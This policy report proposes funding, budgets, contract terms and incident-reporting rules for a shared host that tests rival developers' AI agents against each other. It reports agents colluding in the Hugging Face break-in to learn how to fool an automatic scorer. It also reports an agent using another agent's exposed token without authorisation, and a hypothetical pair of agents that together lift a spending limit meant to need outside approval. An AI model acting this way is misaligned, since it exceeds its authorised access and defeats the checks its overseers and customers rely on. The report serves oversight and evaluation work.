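| Free model access | offers to AVERI from five companies | a developer can withdraw access |

Charging a fee per test creates another problem in cross-play, because each result concerns two companies. If A pays for a pairing with C, C may suspect that the host is working for A. If A and C must split the fee, C can avoid an embarrassing result by refusing to pay its half.

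Membership dues work well when there are many members. The New Hampshire laboratory's 300 customers paid an average of about $27,000 each in 2013, so it could afford to lose almost any one of them, while a host with five members could not. Dues can also buy influence directly, as at the Agentic AI Foundation, where the top tier comes with a board seat. That is normal for an industry group but unsuitable for a body that judges its members' products.

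An equal levy comes closest to the Gujarat design, but the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their pool, so the plants in the reformed group paid nothing for their audits. Developers that fund a pool together would still be the host's only source of income, even if none could hire or dismiss it alone.

CAISI has a public budget, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it does depend on the government, which can understaff a trial or shut it down.

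AVERI, the institute that wrote the assurance levels for AI audits, relies on donations. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. The donors include current and former employees of leading AI developers, but not executives. They also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that sees auditing as a way to check whether its customers meet its standards.

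AVERI is mainly a think tank and doesn't plan to become a large auditor. Its policy against having a majority donor would also suit a host, but gifts from developers' employees would be more awkward for a host than for AVERI, because an employee may own shares whose value depends on the company's next launch. A host that accepted such gifts should at least publish the total from each company's staff.

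Brundage also reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free API credits. Such support is common, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for free access for outside evaluators of the riskiest models. METR's team at Anthropic also receives in-kind help. Free access is worth little compared with salaries, as the budget below shows, but it gives developers influence because even an evaluator that has never taken their money can't work without it.

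Customers could pay instead. Kahn reports Brundage's view that large businesses, insurers and investors may start demanding audits. An insurer that covers losses from failed orders would lose money if the host overlooked a clash, so it would want strict tests. But it would also want to see each agent's results before setting a price, and developers need those results kept secret until launch. The insurer could contribute to the pool and receive only what the public receives, or wait until the agents are on sale.

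### A budget for the five developers

The calculation below covers one year of trials with four rounds, using the relay arrangement in which each developer runs its own agent. The staff cost comes from AVERI's fundraising goal, and the other prices are assumptions.

**Runs.** At 1,500 runs per task, a round of 20 tasks takes 30,000 runs. Re-checks of 20% add 6,000, for a total of 36,000.

**Tokens.** Each agent sends 20 messages in a run. Before each message it has to reread its instructions and the conversation so far, so assume 12,500 tokens per message. That is 250,000 tokens for each agent and 500,000 for each run:

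36,000 runs × 500,000 tokens = 18 billion tokens.

At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, this costs $90,000 a round.

**Staff.** The separate teams and the referees need 12 people, and three more are needed to manage the trial, maintain the relay and oversee security. AVERI's goal of $13 million for 14 people over two years works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including its other running costs. Its staff aren't auditors, so this is only a rough guide.

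| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 people at $464,000 | $6.96 million |
| Tokens | four rounds at $90,000 | $0.36 million |
| Security | live monitoring, guarded rooms, practice break-ins | $1.00 million |
| Insurance and lawyers | one policy and one joint agreement | $0.50 million |
| Second laboratory | staff time for the re-checks | $0.50 million |
| Total | | $9.32 million |

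Staff account for three-quarters of the total and tokens for only 4%. If longer tasks needed ten times as many tokens, the total would rise to $12.56 million. Running the agents in enclaves would raise setup costs. OpenMined's grant for enclave software alone was larger than this annual budget.

The host might save money on staff. In the sales-tax example, ten cells fail almost completely, which would produce about 8,800 failed runs in a round. Reading all of those transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take 12 people about three weeks. But nearly all of these failures have the same cause, so reading a sample would be enough, and a language model could sort the transcripts first. A host that expected mostly simple faults like this could start with a smaller team.

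#### Equal shares or shares by revenue

Suppose the five developers' annual revenues total $40 billion, divided as in the table. In the last column, the developers pay half the money in equal shares and half in proportion to revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal levy | Levy by revenue | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $24 billion | $1.86 million | $5.59 million | $3.73 million |
| B | $12 billion | $1.86 million | $2.80 million | $2.33 million |
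| C | $3 billion | $1.86 million | $0.70 million | $1.28 million |
| D | $900 million | $1.86 million | $0.21 million | $1.04 million |
| E | $100 million | $1.86 million | $0.02 million | $0.94 million |

An equal levy would cost each developer $466,000 per round, within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for a basic audit of one company. It would take 1.9% of E's revenue but less than 0.01% of A's. E might stay out, in which case the other four could not test against its agent.

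A levy based on revenue solves this problem but makes the host depend on A, which would pay 60% of its costs. Under the FCC's ownership rules, a laboratory that gets most of its money from one source counts as subject to that source's direction. The staff would know that most of them would lose their jobs if A left, so A could influence them without making threats.

The mixed levy is a reasonable compromise. A's share falls to 40%, and E pays about half of what it would under an equal levy. The host could reduce A's influence further by collecting two years of payments in advance and keeping them if a developer withdraws. It should also set the levy before the first round, so that no developer can bargain over its share after seeing its results.

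A small developer might still find $940,000 a year too much, and a public grant or a donor could cover part of it. The other members would have a financial reason to admit it, because splitting the total equally among six would lower each member's levy from $1.86 million to $1.73 million. This includes the roughly $1.07 million a year that a sixth developer would add to the total for a team of two and about 40% more runs.

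## What should the agreement say about publication and dangerous findings?

The contract that sets the developers' levy must also specify what everyone may do with the results. Most results will be dull, like the sales-tax clash, and ordinary clauses can cover them. Terms are much harder to write for results that a developer wants to hide or that endanger people outside the trial.

### The clauses

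The host and all five developers would sign one agreement.

| Clause | A workable term | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | developers use the results only to find and repair faults in how agents work together | mining a rival's agent for product ideas |
| No training | nobody trains a model on another developer's messages | distillation |
| Ownership | each developer owns what its agent wrote, and the host may use the whole transcript for the trial | one company publishing both halves of a conversation |
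| Deletion | developers delete rivals' messages after 90 days, and a senior manager signs a statement to that effect | old transcripts turning up in later training data |
| Embargo | results stay secret until launch, up to a final date | revealing a launch early, or burying a result by never launching |
| Withdrawal | a developer may leave between rounds, but results from a round it started stay in | leaving to erase a bad score |
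| Liability | the host pays for careless leaks up to its insurance limit, and without limit for deliberate ones | a host with nothing to lose |
| Disputes | an independent expert decides within five working days, and the host's safety decisions stand meanwhile | using a lawsuit to delay a result until after launch |

The ban on training can hinder repairs, because some faults require retraining, as Claude's price-fixing did. To fix such a fault in B's agent, B's engineers will want to train it on the conversations that went wrong, but half of each conversation belongs to A. They should have to write their own examples of the same situation instead. For the tax clash, B could have two copies of its agent trade a thousand made-up orders, some with tax included and some without.

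The embargo's end date is hard to set because each result concerns two launches. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, a model counts as non-public if the public doesn't yet have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. That definition works for one model, but suppose A launches 30 days after the round and B 150 days after. If the host waits for both, A's customers use an agent with a known fault for 120 days, and if B cancels its launch, the host never publishes the result. For ordinary faults, a reasonable compromise is to publish at the later launch or after 180 days, whichever comes first.

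OpenAI's definition also treats each snapshot of a model as a separate model. Agents in a trial will often be snapshots that never go on sale in exactly that form, so their outputs could stay confidential even after the launch. The agreement should treat a snapshot as released once a product based on it is on the market. The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential. A host should refuse this, because outsiders can't judge its reports without knowing the rules it follows.

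#### Waiving the ban on competitors

Anthropic bans using Claude to build competing products, which would apply to every other developer in the trial. OpenAI similarly bans using its models' output to develop competing models. But the trial is meant to help developers improve their products using what rivals' agents wrote. Without a waiver, B could breach A's terms just by adding a line about tax to its prompt.

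The waiver should name the accounts used in the trial, cover only repairs, and override the ordinary terms where they conflict. It also has to outlast the agreement, because B's later agents will keep the repair, and A shouldn't be able to call that a breach two years later.

### What evaluators can publish now

Evaluators have slowly gained more freedom to publish. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under NDA, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. By June 2026 METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR (2026) reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public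 information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The cuts may be minor. Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report.

METR got better terms for a project with several rival developers, the closest precedent for a cross-play report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, and they saw a draft only a week before planned publication. However, each could redact non-public facts about itself, and could drop out silently at any point before it had approved any of those facts for publication. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor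 central to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

A silent exit would do more damage in a cross-play trial, because a developer that left would take its rivals' results against it too.

The best-documented case of cuts is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also edited the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. It stands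 by its conclusions and states that, apart from the quotations, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. But it admits that while drafting, it was conscious that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. A host that needs five developers to return next quarter would face the same pressure.

An evaluator can still publish findings that a developer doesn't welcome. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. METR released both the original and an updated version of its review and explained the differences. A host could do the same whenever a developer asks for changes.

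The other two evaluators have disclosed less about their terms. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo to redacting sensitive information and refusing work that would misrepresent its results, but doesn't mention whether developers must approve its reports. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published its terms with developers. It has published findings on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 as part of a collaboration with Anthropic, but it's unclear whether it could publish such findings against a developer's wishes.

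A host should give developers a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to mark secrets in a draft. They could remove messages, hidden instructions and product details, but not a conclusion, a total or the fact that something is missing. The expert would settle any disagreement. If a developer didn't reply in time, the host would publish.

The host's staff also need a standard reply to reporters' questions. In its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns that even confirming that it has no access to a model reveals something "by exclusion". If the host says in March that it isn't testing A's agent, then declines to comment in June, reporters will infer that it is now testing the agent.

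### When two agents are dangerous only together

Suppose a customer forbids its purchasing agents to raise their own spending limits without someone else's approval. When A's agent reaches its limit, it asks whoever is available to approve more. B's agent never asks for more money, but it approves almost any polite request. Two copies of A's agent stay within the limit because each refuses the other's requests, and two copies of B's agent do so because neither asks. When A's agent works with B's, they lift the limit in 12 runs out of 100.

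#### Whose failure is it?

The host can learn more by testing each agent with other partners. If B's agent also approves requests from several released agents, it has a fault that will matter almost anywhere. If A's agent keeps asking different partners until one gives in, it has such a fault too. When both agents have faults, both developers should make repairs, even though either repair alone would make this pairing safe. If the agreement required only one repair, each developer would have a reason to wait for the other.

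Something similar has already happened by accident. OpenAI (2026) reports that during UK AISI's July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol used, without authorisation, an access token that another developer's agent had carelessly left exposed in public. The institute had also given the agents internet access without explaining how they could use it, so at least three parties share the blame.

The Hugging Face incident was much larger but involved only one developer's agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

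The test environment sometimes helps cause an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had internet access in three break-ins because a third-party environment was misconfigured, although their instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. A host that investigates an incident will therefore often be investigating itself, so the agreement should let the developers bring in an outside investigator.

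#### May either developer launch?

After a repair, the host has to test the pair again, and 50 clean runs wouldn't be enough. A pair that still fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure (0.95⁵⁰). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the host needs about 300 clean runs.

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, doesn't stop a developer from launching after a finding like this, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Giving the host a veto would probably drive developers away, and a promise by all five to delay launching could break antitrust law. Each developer should decide alone whether to delay, or whether to take a smaller step such as launching an agent that accepts approvals only from people.

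In return, the host should have the right to warn public authorities if a developer is about to launch an agent with a dangerous fault, and to warn customers once the agent is on sale. The host could describe A's part in the failure without naming B.

### Does a failure inside a test count as an incident?

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Does a failure that stays inside a simulation count? |
|---|---|---|
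| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | only in one narrow case |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | probably the same, since its definition closely follows California's |
| EU AI Act | "without undue delay", with limits of 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | no |

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a breach of a model's weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows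 a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is excluded.

A purchasing trial isn't designed to provoke deception, so A might have to report it if its agent hid dangerous activity from A's monitoring. The fourth category doesn't seem to apply if the two agents deceived the host or each other, because the law mentions only deception of the developer. Lifting a simulated spending limit wouldn't count under any of the four categories.

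The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If an unreleased agent escaped the simulation and did real damage, the Act's exemption for testing might apply. But the European Commission treats the duties for the riskiest general-purpose models as covering their whole life, including development, so a developer would be wise to report the incident.

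Most dangerous findings from a trial would therefore trigger no legal duty to report. UK AISI's experience suggests this is a mistake. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its warning that harm may also arise when capable agents act beyond their authorised scope in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". The agreement should create its own duty to report any failure that would have been a reportable incident outside the simulation.

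#### When the clock starts

These laws place the duty on developers, who may hear about a failure late. UK AISI noticed its agents' activity on July 28 and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Out-Law. AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and published its account the next day. A 72-hour deadline counted from July 28 would have expired three days before OpenAI heard about it. The agreement should require a trial host to tell the developers involved within 24 hours and to immediately warn anyone outside the trial who is in danger.

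A short reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on July 19. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on July 20 and admitted it publicly on July 21, well within 72 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a longer gap. The earliest incident happened in April, Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30, and two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. Live monitoring would have helped more in either case than a shorter reporting deadline.

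The first report should cover only what happened, which agents took part and whether anyone is still in danger, because early explanations are often wrong. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. A month later, METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The developers in a trial could give their employees the same permission in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it during an emergency.

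### What an NDA can't forbid

The law lets some people report a danger whatever they have signed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employer that leaves notice of this protection out of its confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from them under the Act. SB 53 also protects developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. No contract can stop them from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

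In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It extends to contractors, and nobody can waive it by contract. British law also voids any clause that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure.

In the United States, the host's staff would see more of the testing than anyone else but have the weakest whistleblower protection. SB 53 covers developers' employees, not those of an outside laboratory. The trade secret immunity covers only disclosures about a suspected violation of law, and it isn't illegal for two agents to lift a simulated spending limit.

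The contract excerpts that OpenAI published wouldn't fill this gap. They allow disclosures "required by law or court order", provided that OpenAI can take part in the proceeding. But a whistleblower's report is usually voluntary, and warning the company first could defeat the report's purpose. The trial agreement should therefore let any employee of the host or a developer report a serious danger to a named public authority without telling anyone else. Allowing reports only to authorities, not the press, would keep most secrets safe, though someone could file a records request for a report sent to a federal agency.

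### Borrowing deadlines from software security

Software researchers have long dealt with companies reluctant to fix a flaw or admit to it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the maker privately and publishes it after a set period, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. The team allows only 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days.

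A fixed deadline prevents a company from extending the secrecy by doing nothing, but not everyone accepts one. In the August 2025 version of its policy on flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI declined to commit to strict timelines. Instead, it listed conditions for publishing, such as the maker's permission or credible evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw. OpenAI may also inform appropriate third parties without the maker's consent. This flexibility can work when one company decides, but five rivals would argue over every case.

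A host could adopt the 90-day and 7-day limits for dangerous findings, with the shorter one for failures that are already harming people. But software flaws differ from joint failures in several ways:

- **There are two makers.** Software has had cases like this too. Google told chip makers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned a joint announcement for January 9, 2018. Outsiders began to guess the problem from changes to public software, and the companies had to publish on January 3. If A changes how its agent asks for approval, B's customers may similarly work out why.
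- **A repair may be partial.** A programmer can often close a software flaw completely, while retraining might only cut a failure rate from 12% to 2%. The agreement has to define "fixed" beforehand, for example as 300 clean runs.
- **Ninety days can be a whole release cycle.** If A launches on day 10, its customers would use the faulty agent for 80 days before the host published. At launch the host should at least tell customers how to avoid the danger, such as by not letting the agent accept approvals from other agents. It could hold back the transcripts until A makes a repair or the deadline passes.
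- **Published weights can't be recalled.** For these models the host should finish its dangerous tests before release, and might have to keep the details of an attack secret for good.

Agents outside the trial may have the same weakness. If B's agent approves any polite request, agents from developers that didn't sign the agreement may do so too. The agreement should let the host warn those developers about the general weakness without naming B or showing them the transcripts.
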